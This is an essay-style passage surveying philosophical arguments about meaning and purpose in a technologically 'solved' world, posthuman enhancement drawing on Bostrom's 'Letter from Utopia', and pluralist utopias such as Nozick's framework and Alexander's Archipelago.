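Competition from machines is a bigger threat to purposes that come from other people's wishes. Such a purpose lasts only as long as the other person wants a human to fulfil the wish. A mother who wants a visit from her son will not accept a substitute, but someone who only wants good company might. Greenberg mentions a friend who would rather talk to an AI than to some of her other friends. She still prefers to discuss her problems with him, but he wonders whether an AI will replace him too. Bostrom accepts that artificial companions may become more charming than most people.

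### Does a meaningful life have to do any good?

The philosopher Susan Wolf offers a way to judge these defences. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a life has meaning when a person loves something worth loving and engages with it in a positive way. Both parts are necessary. A doctor who does valuable work but is bored by every patient does not get meaning from it, and neither does someone who happily spends all day on crossword puzzles, if crosswords are not worth that much devotion.

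By this standard, pleasure alone fails, because the person is not engaged with anything of value. Caring for a friend clearly passes. Studying great art or mathematics should also pass, since Wolf does not require results. People can engage with something valuable by honouring it as well as by creating or protecting it. Games are a borderline case. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that achieving something difficult is good in itself, however trivial the goal, which would make a lifetime of chess more valuable than it looks. Wolf's remark about crosswords suggests that she would not consider difficulty alone enough.

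Thaddeus Metz, another philosopher, sets a stricter condition for a meaningful life, which Bostrom discusses at length. As Hammerton explains it, Metz thinks such a life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines made all human effort redundant, nobody could meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that already exist.

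An ordinary case supports him. A bedridden old woman may love her family and follow everything they do, even though she can no longer do anything for them. Few people would call her life meaningless. Metz's defenders could reply that her life has meaning because of what she did before she fell ill, and a person born into a solved world would have no such past.

Bostrom also proposes his own theory, that meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and reaches beyond everyday concerns. Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration but notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. He also complains that Bostrom suggests intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning but never explains how to weigh these against meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the exchange is worth making. The book ends without an answer because a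 dean cuts short the final lecture. Chace quotes a remark by Bostrom's own students that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery".

### Purposes that anyone could drop

People can drop most of their present purposes. A surgeon can retire early, and a novelist can burn her manuscript. So a golfer's freedom to walk off the course whenever she likes doesn't show that golf gives her no real purpose. Golf does differ from surgery in that the reason to finish a round disappears if the golfer loses interest in finishing it, whereas a surgeon's patients still need their operations if she loses interest in her work.

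Purposes that come from other people are more like the surgeon's. A man may stop caring whether he visits his mother, but she will still be hurt if he stays away. In a plastic utopia she could edit her feelings so that his absence no longer hurt, and he might ask her to. But that would not give her what she wanted, which was for him to visit.

The pledge about Everest also passes this test, because one person really will be miserable if the other stays at home. But it still feels fake, because the misery serves only to give the climber a task. A need can be created deliberately without being fake. Parents deliberately have a baby who will need feeding for years, but her life is worth having for its own sake. A choir is more like having a baby than like the pledge. Its altos depend on its tenors because they want to sing together, and nobody has to be unhappy for the arrangement to work.

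People might also try to make a purpose more real by giving up the power to drop it. Astral Codex Ten is most enthusiastic about a suggestion Bostrom makes only in passing, to set aside zones where the machines will not help. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. The reviewer asks what should happen if she changed her mind and called for rescue. A safe word would save her life but would also remove the danger she came for. Without one, the climb would be riskier but not obviously more worth doing. Similarly, a prisoner whose guards would not release him until he finished a jigsaw would have a purpose he could not drop, but that would not make the jigsaw itself more worthwhile.

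Whether anything worthwhile depends on a person keeping a purpose matters more than whether she can give it up. A solved world would have fewer such purposes than ours, and most would come from people who care about one another. Someone with close friends and a demanding choir might hardly notice the loss. A solitary engineer who finds purpose in his work would have much more to fear, and taking up a hobby such as golf would be little consolation.

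Robin Hanson doubts that people in such a world would share these concerns. He expects future cultures to change at least as much as technology does. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he objects that Bostrom writes for people like himself, whom Hanson describes as leftist academics in rich Western societies. He says Bostrom has little to offer anyone who cares about honour, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky.

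If he is right, people born into a solved world may not mind that nobody depends on them. Bostrom similarly says that distaste for artificial friends may partly reflect how older people grew up. But the first people to live there would have grown up expecting to be useful. A forty-year-old nurse whose hospital closed because nobody fell ill any more would be glad for the patients, but she might miss the ward for years. In a plastic utopia she could have that feeling removed, but she might reasonably refuse because she would lose part of what had made her a good nurse.

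## How far could life exceed the best we know?

The nurse can say what she would miss about her ward, but she would find it much harder to say what she might gain if people could enlarge their minds and feelings, because some of the gains might be unlike anything a human being has experienced. In "Letter from Utopia", Bostrom tries to make readers want those gains anyway. His narrator, the reader's possible future self, admits that writing is inadequate for describing them and compares the attempt to using a pen against a charging war elephant.

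The narrator therefore asks readers to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in creative work, in a triumph with friends or in a conversation on a terrace one starry night. He suggests that in the best of these moments, people feel they have woken up, and they wonder why life can't always be like this. Within an hour, the "soot" of ordinary life begins to settle on the memory, and before long they can hardly believe that anything so good is possible.

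Appealing to readers' memories is a sensible way to argue, because those memories are the only evidence in the letter that doesn't come from the narrator. His own word is very weak evidence, since he is a fictional character who says he will exist only if readers do what he asks.

He then asks for longer life, greater minds and deeper well-being. He says that seventy years are too few for a soul to mature, and that any death before the end of the universe is premature if the life was good. He argues that getting rid of misery isn't enough, because people should be able to have pleasures that are now out of their reach.

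To argue for enlarging the mind, he asks readers to imagine a world without music, and then to ask what other harmonies might exist that they lack the ears to hear. People who had never heard music would not miss it, so we can't conclude that our lives lack nothing just because we don't notice a gap. This doesn't show that there is a gap, but it would be a surprising coincidence if the senses that helped our ancestors survive gave us access to everything worth experiencing.

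### Two versions of the letter

Bostrom has rewritten the letter several times, and one change affects the argument. In a version dated 31 December 2005, he calls the reader's best moment a landmark that "shows a direction". If the tallest peak the reader knows is eight kilometres above her plain, she would have to go another million light years in the same direction to reach the narrator, which is more than a billion billion times as far.

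In the 2020 version, the narrator says that the reader's best moment is no closer to his life than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. This conveys the distance better but weakens the argument. Someone who climbs a mountain gets slightly nearer to the stars, but nobody gets nearer to the sun by writing the word in bigger letters. If the reader's best moment is only a word for something else, she can learn much less from it about which way to go. The 2020 narrator still says that what is possible for humans is enough to start people off in the right direction, which fits the mountain image better than the ink one.

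Carlsmith recommends the 2008 version because the later one leaves out some of his favourite parts. In one passage he quotes, the narrator tells readers that they have seen the potential for a higher life and hold "the fading proof" in their hands. In the 2020 version the proof is gone, and readers feel only a faint draught through a door. Carlsmith's own argument relies on the idea that a good memory proves something, which is probably why he prefers the earlier text.

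### Bananas and pure light

Carlsmith worries that concrete utopias, the kind with specific and familiar detail, are too small, though he doesn't find them especially unattractive and says that Omelas without the child doesn't sound so bad. A friend of his hopes to spend the future sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games, though Carlsmith thinks he is at least partly joking. Literary utopias are more elaborate, but most still contain people like us with better politics and fewer problems.

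Carlsmith borrows an example from a 2015 interview with Bostrom, who imagined the great apes discussing whether to evolve into humans. They might have listed having a lot of bananas as one advantage. We can now have as many bananas as we like, but an ape who expected only bananas would have failed to foresee music, friendship by letter and the theory of evolution. Carlsmith thinks we make the same mistake when we imagine the best possible future as a tidier version of the present.

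Sublime utopias avoid this mistake by stressing how far the good future exceeds our understanding, but they may leave readers with nothing to want. At the extreme, Carlsmith writes, they are "pure light, with nothing to see". He compares two accounts of heaven. In one, angels sing hymns and people see their families again. In the other, the soul enjoys eternal union with God in perfect love, which no finite mind can comprehend. Someone who dislikes hymns can object to the first but may feel nothing about the second. Accounts of hell have the same problem, since separation from God is a lot less frightening than torture.

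Readers can at least picture a life they would like in an abstract utopia such as Nozick's, but nobody can picture what a far larger mind would experience. Carlsmith therefore recommends Bostrom's method, which he describes as extrapolating the trajectory of life's best moments. The reader starts from something she has felt and imagines going further in the same direction.

### The argument from the best moments

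Carlsmith's argument has four steps:

1. The best experiences that any human has had are possible, because they have happened.
2. Whatever goes on in people's brains and bodies during those experiences is movement in some direction that people care about.
3. Human brains are far from the limits of physics, so brains or similar physical systems could go much further in that direction.
4. Going much further would be much better, judged by what we ourselves value.

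If all four claims are true, life could be far better than the best anyone has known. The argument doesn't require the technology to be close, or peak experiences to reveal truths science cannot reach. Carlsmith considers the first claim more or less proved. He thinks we basically know the other three, though without strict proof.

The first step shows that bliss is possible for an hour at a wedding, but not that it could last a year. Bostrom's narrator concedes that people are often relieved when normal life returns, because they are not built for lasting bliss. A mother might be overwhelmed with love when she first holds her daughter, and still need to calm down before she can change a nappy. A different kind of brain might feel that love and stay calm enough for the nappy, but nobody has had one, so this possibility depends on the third step rather than on past experience.

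People can also misjudge how important their best moments are. Carlsmith quotes William James, who wrote in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) that other forms of consciousness lie just beyond our normal one, behind "the filmiest of screens". James drew that conclusion after breathing nitrous oxide. In the same passage, he says that the gas seems to reveal one depth of truth after another, but that any words left when it wears off turn out to be nonsense. He concluded that such states can open up a region without giving anyone a map of it. Astral Codex Ten raises the same worry about Bostrom's utopians. Many people call a mystical vision or a trip on the drug MDMA the most meaningful experience of their lives, and a society that could produce such feelings at will might produce many that were mistaken.

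How much this matters depends on what makes the best moments good. *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, a Qualia Computing blog post that reprints the letter, holds that value comes from how an experience feels. It accuses fun theory of a "severe delusion" in locating value in what the experience is about. If the post is right, a false feeling of insight could be as good as a true one. But anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine for the sake of real friends will say that the terrace conversation was good because of the friend. In that case, people would need both an improved brain and something that surpasses friendship by as much as the new feeling surpasses the old one.

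For the third step, Carlsmith points out that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most. Light travels about a million times faster. He adds that fairly small changes in brain chemistry can take a person from misery to joy, and that the changes in brain size and structure that separate ants from mice, monkeys and humans are small compared with what is possible.

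These facts show that minds could be much larger and faster, but not that love or joy increases with wattage. The word "direction" could mean two things. It might mean some physical quantity that rises when people are happiest, such as activity in certain cells. That quantity could certainly rise further, but more might not be better, just as raising the volume of a concert from a whisper improves it only until it becomes painfully loud. Or "direction" might mean whatever makes the best moments good. More of that is better by definition, but we can't infer from watts and neurons how much more there could be.

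Some people object that this sounds like religion and call it the "rapture of the nerds". Carlsmith replies that a real utopia would be a physical place with frictions, disputes and limits, and without any promise of perfection or eternity. He also thinks hope, wonder and humility would be fitting attitudes towards it, whatever else people direct them at. His reply seems right, since a claim can resemble a religious one without being false. But the resemblance is still a reason for care, because people who long for heaven may accept weak evidence for something like it.

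### Do our values reach as far as minds could?

Carlsmith thinks the argument is most likely to fail if humans cannot value anything very different in depth and intensity from what they have now. Most of the vast number of possible minds would then be no better than ours by our standards. Utopia would be modest because "our values are small", not because of physical limits.

The story about the apes supports this worry as well as his hopes. We think the change from ape to human was a great improvement, but we are judging it as humans. An ape who understood what was coming might reply that she cared about bananas, her infants and being groomed, and had no use for sonnets. Her kind did not gain much either, since chimpanzees today live in shrinking forests, partly because of what humans have done with their larger brains.

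Growing up is a more hopeful comparison. A five-year-old who hears that adults spend whole evenings talking might pity them. She doesn't want such evenings now, but few people would say that when she is grown they will be good only for somebody else. Bostrom's narrator makes this comparison when he says that the change can be as gradual as a baby growing into an adult, and that readers will never meet a wall of blinding light or have to throw themselves off a cliff.

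Bostrom gives the idea a philosophical basis in another essay, *Transhumanist Values* (2005). He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is valuable for a person if she would want to want it once she was fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, people can have values they know nothing about. String quartets may already be valuable for a man who has never heard one, and in the same way, some kind of experience we have not imagined may already be valuable for us.

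Lewis's theory relies on the judgment of a version of the person who is acquainted with the thing being valued. This works best when becoming acquainted with it leaves her much the same, as hearing a quartet does. To know what it is like to have a mind the size of a planet, she would need to have one, and whoever then had it might want many things that she would not. The theory gives no criterion for which changes she can go through and still count as a version of herself.

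The reversal test may give Carlsmith only limited support. It would be odd if the highest level of joy worth having were the highest that any human had happened to reach, but someone can pass the test by explaining why human goods should fit human limits, and several philosophers have tried to do this.

### Goods that depend on limits

Bostrom's narrator tells readers they must travel like Odysseus until they reach his shore. Odysseus is an awkward choice of hero because he turned down something quite like Utopia. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make him immortal and ageless if he stays with her. He agrees that his wife Penelope is less beautiful than Calypso, but he still chooses to go home to her.

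The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses this choice in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She thinks that much of what people admire in Odysseus would make no sense in a god's life. He is brave because he can die, and his loyalty matters because he and Penelope have few years and much to lose. An athlete's victory counts because human legs get tired. Nussbaum sees striving to do better as part of a good human life and does not want people to accept every limit, but she objects to the wish to exchange human life for another kind of life.

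Nicholas Agar makes a related case in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He supports moderate improvements to human abilities but opposes radical ones, which would take people far beyond what is now humanly possible. A jogger can imagine what the last miles of a marathon are like for a champion, which is part of why she enjoys watching, but she could not imagine the experience of a runner who covered the distance in ten minutes. Agar thinks that improvement beyond some level takes value away, because it cuts people off from the activities and relationships that made the ability worth having.

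Much of this could remain if human abilities grew. A runner with stronger legs could run up steeper mountains and still get tired, and if her friends had changed with her, they would know how it felt. The loss Agar describes falls mainly on the people left behind, or on someone who changes alone. Nussbaum's point about courage is harder to answer, because nobody can be brave about death where death is no longer a threat. But most parents would gladly give up the chance to be brave at a child's bedside if the child never fell ill. Some goods matter largely because they help people through bad things, and losing them along with the bad things may be a fair exchange.

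Andy Miah, who studies the ethics of technology, answered Bostrom in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (Miah, 2007), writing as the narrator's "Previous Self". He doubts that life would be better as an unbroken series of blissful moments. He feels that the love between him and his partner grows stronger every day, but they have also been through hardship together, and he can't easily separate the bliss from the hardship.

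He contrasts the hardship of raising a child, which he would keep, with a lifetime of kidney stones, which he would not. This distinction is more useful than a general defence of suffering because it separates difficulty that is part of a good thing from difficulty that only comes before it. Sleepless nights may be part of being a parent. Kidney stones are not part of any good thing, although a couple might remember with affection how one of them drove the other to hospital. A utopia that kept the first kind of difficulty and cured the second would meet most of Miah's objection.

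Miah is also suspicious of the narrator's tone. He writes that many people have believed themselves superior to others, and that the results have made him wary of anyone who talks like that. He thinks the narrator seems out of touch in wishing "peace" and "prosperity" to people who are far from having either. The narrator of the 2020 version has at least experienced life in a slum, a sweatshop and an empty house with long afternoons, though Bostrom may or may not have added these with Miah in mind.

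Miah's postscript reports that a second letter has arrived, apparently from the utopians' successors, who say that everything has gone wrong and that readers should ignore the first letter. The joke is a fair criticism of testimony from the future, because anybody can invent it and one invented letter cancels another. But the argument from memory doesn't depend on any letter from Utopia.

### Is Utopia worth the loss of fragility?

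Schuster and Woods (2021) make a broader criticism in *Calamity Theory*, a book whose last chapter is about Bostrom's letter. They draw on existentialism, a philosophical tradition that starts from what it is like to live as a particular, mortal person. In this tradition, people care about themselves and others because nothing guarantees that any of them will last. Schuster and Woods argue that Bostrom wants to keep the rewards of such a life without the conditions that produce them, and that his programme would "de-existentialize the human". They call it self-defeating to use the human condition in order to escape it.

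Their argument applies to beings who could not lose anything, but much less clearly to the people in the letter. Bostrom's narrator still expects to die in the end and calls death "the darkness that ultimately surrounds all life". His society is unfinished, and somebody in it finds it tragic when a snowman melts. Greater safety also doesn't seem to make people care less. In 1800 more than a third of the world's children died before the age of five, and parents today in countries where almost no children die that young are hardly less devoted.

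Schuster and Woods consider an objection from the philosopher Ray Brassier, who asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as fixed facts. They reply that putting all of these under human control could be unwise even if none of them is sacred, because technologies powerful enough to rebuild the human condition might also make mistakes impossible to undo. Schuster and Woods do not oppose all change, and they allow that some kinds of superintelligence might even give people more room to care for one another.

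They also rely on Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote after the Second World War about the ethics of powerful technology. Jonas thought that people owe future generations a world fit to live in and must preserve the human capacity for responsibility. He denied that anyone has a duty to achieve utopia, immortality or an end to suffering. The utopians in Bostrom's letter take nearly the opposite view, and feel guilty that people could have created Utopia sooner. Jonas and Carlsmith disagree less than this contrast suggests, because Utopia could be as good as Carlsmith thinks even if nobody had a duty to build it.

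Bostrom's fullest reply to worries like these is "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The capacities he means are healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion, which match the letter's three transformations. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. This could be true even if most posthuman lives were worthless.

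He supports it by describing gradual changes. At first you feel more energetic, your mind is clearer and a minor knee problem clears up. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday in excellent health. You have invented new forms of art, and you listen to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above the bland music in shops. You talk with your friends in a language that grew out of English but can express thoughts that nobody has today.

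The story improves on the letter in that no single stage sounds like the end of a human life. A reader who welcomes the better knee has to say where she would stop. She might stop where Agar would, when she could no longer share her life with people she loves, or where Nussbaum would, when nothing serious could happen to her. The birthday party passes both tests if her friends have changed with her, but a billion-year-old mind the size of a planet might fail them.

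### Choosing what nobody can try first

Even if a posthuman life would be good, a person deciding whether to begin one may be unable to tell. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. One of her examples is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they tell you it is wonderful but you can't understand until you try. Once you are a vampire, you can't go back. You can't work out how much you would like it, because you have never experienced anything similar. You also can't simply trust your friends, because they now have the tastes of vampires.

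Bostrom's narrator resembles those friends. He tells readers that they would call Utopia home if they visited for a single day. He may be right, but their agreement might only show that the visit had changed them. Karnofsky suggests that digital people could send a copy ahead and ask how it went, but the copy's answer would have the same problem if it came back with new values.

Paul suggests that someone can still choose such a life to discover what it is like, without claiming to know that she will enjoy it. People already make choices like this, for example when they decide to have a first child. Small, reversible steps would also help. A woman could try a slightly better memory for a month, give it up for a week and then compare. Both times, she would be similar enough to her old self to judge fairly.

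Taking small steps doesn't remove the problem, because a thousand sensible steps might lead her somewhere she would at first have refused to go. It is hard to say whether that would be a mistake, since the five-year-old who pitied adults for their conversations would also have refused to become one.

### Must a better world be frightening?

Carlsmith thinks utopia would be alien, but that we would recognise it if we really understood it. We would see in it a much greater form of what moved us in our own best moments. Arena Magazine's reviewer doubts that much would stay familiar. The reviewer thinks anyone who lived to see a solved world would want to change, so it is a fantasy to picture *Homo sapiens* ruling it with desires left over from the African savanna.

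Yudkowsky expects that a much better future would shock us. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin was intelligent and forward-looking, and would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Our own reactions to the past suggest how quickly standards change. Films from around 1950 sometimes show a man slapping a woman, and in the sixteenth century people set fire to cats for entertainment. If a good future differs from our time as much as ours differs from the past, some of it should disturb us precisely because it is better. Yudkowsky thinks authors fail at utopia partly because they try to make it comforting and safe.

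He tested this by writing fiction. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it to an imagined world. For example, he values science as public knowledge, so in this world it is rude to discuss science in public, as it is to reveal how a film ends. He meant to invent a place where he would not fit in, but was surprised to find that he longed to live there. He began to wonder whether his earlier, more sensible proposals would mostly have pleased people who feared death and injury, and offered less to people who no longer did.

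The next post in the series, "Building Weirdtopia" (2009), turns this into an exercise. Yudkowsky observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm their authors' existing beliefs. A libertarian, for example, imagines a utopia where liberty works well and a dystopia where things go badly without it. A weirdtopia is a world that is arguably better but offends its author's original sensibilities. Yudkowsky invites readers to invent one for each of several areas, including economics, sex and government, which is surprisingly difficult.

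Yudkowsky's experiment has an obvious weakness. The ideas that shocked him had already struck him as arguably good, so it isn't surprising that he came to like them. He may also have grown used to them, which happens with bad ideas too. He doesn't claim that shock is evidence of quality. The vast majority of possible changes would make the world worse, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying bad arguments.

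Yudkowsky's view is compatible with Carlsmith's, because Yudkowsky is describing a visitor who has had no time to adapt and Carlsmith is describing one who has come to understand the place. They would disagree only about a good world that still repelled a visitor who fully understood it, and neither says that such a world exists.

### Good shocks and bad ones

A reader called dubious, commenting on *31 Laws of Fun*, asked how anyone knows that the world has improved since Franklin's time. Dubious suggested that Franklin might be horrified because some of our world is horrifying and his moral thinking was better than ours. Another reader, Vulture, replied that people's most basic values have changed little since then. If that is true, Franklin and a modern guide could argue about the differences by appealing to values they share.

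Some changes would be easy to justify to a visitor from the past. Franklin lost a four-year-old son to smallpox in 1736, so he would not need modern values to welcome the end of the disease, nor would the villager from the year 1000 need them to be glad that children survive. If visitors find more of what they already cared about in a world that shocks them, that is evidence in its favour.

The guide would find other changes harder to explain. Franklin enslaved people for much of his life, and in 1750 he might have been appalled to hear that a Black man would one day lead his country. But in 1763 he visited a school for Black children in Philadelphia and came away with a higher opinion of their abilities, and by 1787 he was president of a society for abolishing slavery. He changed his mind because he had learned something about other people, not because anyone had altered his brain, and he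 could have explained his reasons to his younger self.

Huxley's *Brave New World* does badly by this standard. The state trains boys from infancy to feel contempt for strong emotions, so they never weigh any reasons for it. A visitor might come to share their contempt after enough of the same training, but that would be no evidence that they were right. People's approval of a world is very weak evidence that it is good if they approve only after being conditioned or edited.

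The visitor should also ask whom the custom harms. Yudkowsky's secret science might give thousands of people the joy of discovery, but it would be monstrous if a child died because her doctor had not yet worked out that germs exist. One of his readers liked the idea of using textbooks only as a last resort, like the printed solution to a video game, but said he would still look up the cure for cancer. The custom is odd but mostly harmless as long as people can look up cures. Otherwise, patients would have good reason to complain, even if everyone else had got used to it.

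These questions become less useful as the minds grow larger. Franklin could follow an explanation of vaccines, but no explanation of a planet-sized mind's pleasures would mean much to him, or to us. The best we can hope for then is a chain of people, each able to understand the next and to say honestly whether the last change was worth making. Some of them would probably decide they had gone far enough. A woman who was happy at 170, with her friends, her new music and a knee that no longer hurt, could stay as she was without having to show that the planet-sized minds had made a mistake.

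## Can one future suit everyone?

The woman who stops at 170 and a friend who goes on to a planet-sized mind could each be choosing well, but no single way of life would suit them both. Many utopian authors have assumed that one society is best for everybody. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked that assumption in an address that The New York Review of Books published in March 1988. He traced it to Plato and identified three beliefs in it: that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together.

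Berlin lost his faith in the last of these when he read Machiavelli, who wanted to revive something like the Roman Republic. That required proud, brave and forceful citizens, and people who practised Christian humility would be trampled. Machiavelli denied that a state could have both kinds of virtue, though he did not condemn the Christian ones. Berlin saw similar conflicts elsewhere. Strict justice leaves no room for mercy, spontaneity gets in the way of careful planning, and total liberty for the strong is deadly for the weak. He concluded that a world containing every good is incoherent as well as out of reach.

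Abundance would ease some of these conflicts but not all of them. Berlin argues that anyone who describes a world where justice and mercy never conflict must mean something else by those words. His argument is convincing here, since a judge can't give a thief the full sentence he deserves and also let him off, however rich the country is. It is less convincing for another of his examples, an artist who plunges his family into squalor for the sake of a masterpiece. In a solved world the family might still miss his company, but they would have a warm house and plenty to eat, which would remove the worst of the conflict.

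Berlin's examples support the claim that a single life can't contain every good. Nobody can be a hermit and a devoted parent at the same time. A person who lived for a thousand years could try both, but she still couldn't marry five times and also be faithful to one husband all her life. It doesn't follow that a single civilisation can't contain every good, because some of its people can be hermits while others are devoted parents.

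Some goods conflict across a whole society. A society can't keep everyone's wealth equal and also leave people free to grow richer than their neighbours. Isaiah Berlin takes a more unsettling example from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who thought the cruel society of Homer's Greece produced poems that a more enlightened age could not. But a civilisation of many separate societies could have equality in one place and free enterprise in another. Robert Nozick proposed a utopia of this kind.

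### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick agreed that people can't have every good at once. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) quotes him as saying that the world he would most like to live in will not be precisely the one someone else would choose. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he turns this into a thought experiment in which you imagine the world you would most like to live in, including its inhabitants, and it comes into existence. Its inhabitants have the same power as you, so any of them can imagine a better world and move there, and the people in that world can do the same. If too many leave, you can abandon your world and imagine another.

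Nozick asks whether this process would ever end. He uses "association" for a world that anyone may leave and "east-berlin" for one that stops some people from leaving. An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that she would rather join and believes would last.

If you imagined a world where you were king and everyone else worked for you, your subjects would leave, because they would be better off in the same world without you. More generally, an association is unstable if some of its members would each do better by leaving together. An association also won't admit anyone who takes more from the others than she contributes. But a member need not accept much less than she contributes. If a village would gain 10 units of benefit from a baker and offers her only 6, another village that would gain as much can offer 7, and the bidding continues until she gets nearly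 10. Nozick concludes that people in a stable association receive what they contribute, unless they all accept some other principle, such as equal shares.

This sounds hard on a man who needs a lot of care and can do little work. He would have to rely on gifts, on people who enjoyed his company, or on a community that believed in sharing. Nozick allows for all of these but doesn't guarantee any.

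He doesn't prove that stable associations exist, either. In one of his examples, a community of n people produces n² units of benefit and shares them equally, so each person gets n. Anyone would get more in a larger community, so people would keep moving to bigger ones forever.

Nozick also forbids you to imagine inhabitants in a way that you know will make them want to stay. Otherwise, you could imagine people who want nothing more than to be your slaves, and they would never leave. This technicality in a thought experiment would be one of the most important laws in a society that could edit minds or create digital people.

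Real communities also differ from imagined ones in that they have to find members among people who already exist, and they can harm one another. Moving and finding out what other places are like both cost money, and leaders may try to keep members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick still thinks more people could live roughly as they wish with many kinds of community than with one. He asks readers to design a single society that would be best for Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Socrates and the baseball player Yogi Berra, among others, and to decide whether it would have marriage, religion or danger. He finds it incredible that there is one best answer. He concludes that utopia is a framework for utopias, in which people may try to live by their own ideal but may not impose it on anyone else.

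Ralf Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that, outside the thought experiment, people may stay in a community because leaving is too hard or because somebody is forcing them to. A community's stability therefore doesn't show that its members think it is the best. He also doubts that the framework would inspire people who don't value diversity or free choice. Karnofsky's respondents, at least, liked the freest utopia best.

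### Four doors and an archipelago

Karnofsky offers a smaller version of Nozick's idea. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, each leading to one of the worlds in his range, from the one most like today's to the one of constant pleasure.

Each person chooses a door and how she will later reconsider that choice. For example, she might always remember the waiting room and be able to return by silently reciting a pass code. Or she might forget that she can leave, find herself back in the room after ten years, and then decide whether to return to the same life. People live roughly 500 years, long enough for about two tries of 60 or 70 years behind each door. Anyone can design another world and add a door for it, and that world may have its own waiting room.

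The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined an arrangement closer to ordinary politics. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) begins with the liberal rule that people may do as they like if they harm nobody, which is hard to apply when they disagree about what counts as harm. Alexander supposes that a wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to settle one. Conservatives can found a community that bans indecent films, and radicals can found one that bans slurs. A central government, UniGov, prevents wars and pollution between islands, stops communities from broadcasting unwanted culture at one another, and gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave.

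In one version of the post, Alexander says he invented Archipelago for a role-playing game before he knew others had reached the same idea. He considered it the culmination of liberal principles, while Nozick had reached it from libertarian ones and the writer Mencius Moldbug from conservative ones. It counts in the idea's favour that people with such different politics arrived at it, but they disagreed about important details. In Moldbug's version, for example, companies own the small states, and residents can leave but not vote.

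### Children, and people who forget

Choosing a door from a waiting room works for adults who arrive from elsewhere, but newborns can't choose. People behind most of Karnofsky's doors have families, and their children will grow up in worlds their parents chose.

Alexander answers that UniGov should teach every child about the other islands and how to reach them. This deliberately breaks the rule that each community decides how much contact it has with outside culture. The pseudonymous AI safety writer plex similarly said in an interview about utopia that children need to know about other worlds as well as have the right to move to them.

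The Old Order Amish in the United States show how hard it is to give people a fair choice about whether to leave their community. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Young Amish people decide for themselves whether to accept baptism, and most do. A nineteen-year-old woman who is thinking of leaving has had less schooling than most Americans her age, and nearly everyone she loves lives in the community. She may stay because she thinks it is the best life for her, or because leaving is too hard. A government could make leaving easier by paying for her travel and education, but it couldn't replace the family she would leave behind.

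Choosing to forget the exit raises a different problem. A person who wants a life with serious stakes may have good reason to forget, because an easy way out can spoil a challenge even for someone who never uses it. Suppose she chooses the world most like today's and forgets the waiting room for ten years. In the third year she marries, and in the fifth her husband drowns. She agreed to forget before she met him, and now she doesn't know that she could go somewhere else. Karnofsky stipulates that people who remember the room can't reliably convince those who chose to forget it.

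The ten-year limit makes this easier to defend, because when it ends she will remember what she agreed to and can judge whether it was worth it. She could never do that if she had agreed to forget forever. Somebody could also fetch her early if she became desperate, but they would have to watch her life without her knowing.

A limit is even more important for people who choose constant pleasure. Someone in a happy stupor is unlikely to recite a pass code, even if she would want to leave were her mind clear. She would have a choice again if she returned to the waiting room after ten years with her ordinary judgement restored, and it would be unwise to go through that door on any other terms.

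### Communities that do harm

Nozick admits that people might unanimously accept an atrocious principle. A monastery that wakes its monks at two in the morning is strict but harmless if they want to be there. An island whose charter lets husbands beat their wives is a much harder case, even if every wife signed it, because a woman who is afraid of her husband isn't free to leave. Plex's interviewer suggested that such places would die out within a couple of generations because children would leave once they learned that they could, but this would be little help to children who are too young to leave.

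The right to leave protects only those who can use it. A man in a private virtual world could create a thousand digital people and torment them. UniGov could offer to let them leave, but the offer would not help a mind as simple as a calf's, which could not understand it, or a mind he had designed to love him whatever he did. Nozick's rule against imagining willing slaves would forbid creating the devoted mind. A government would have to turn that rule into a law about which minds people may create, and its inspectors would need a way to look inside private worlds.

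Any such law would favour some people's values over others'. Some people might want to live as hunter-gatherers. plex would let them, but suggests that they might have to hunt convincing imitations that cannot suffer instead of real animals. The interviewer thought very few of them would be satisfied with that. A hunter who wants to kill a real deer and a neighbour who cares what happens to the deer can't settle their disagreement by moving to different islands.

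Berlin thought that most people, across many societies, condemn slavery and torture for pleasure. A framework could begin with rules that have this much support, but those rules would not settle the question about the deer.

### Goods that need other people

Nozick distinguishes between people who are content to live by their own ideal, missionaries who want others to adopt it freely, and imperialists who would force them to. Nozick's framework can give imperialists a community that follows their principles in every detail, but not a world where everyone does. Bader argues that everyone's preferences about their own community could in principle be satisfied together, but that preferences about other people's communities often contradict one another. A framework that aims to be best for everyone therefore has to leave out preferences about other people's communities.

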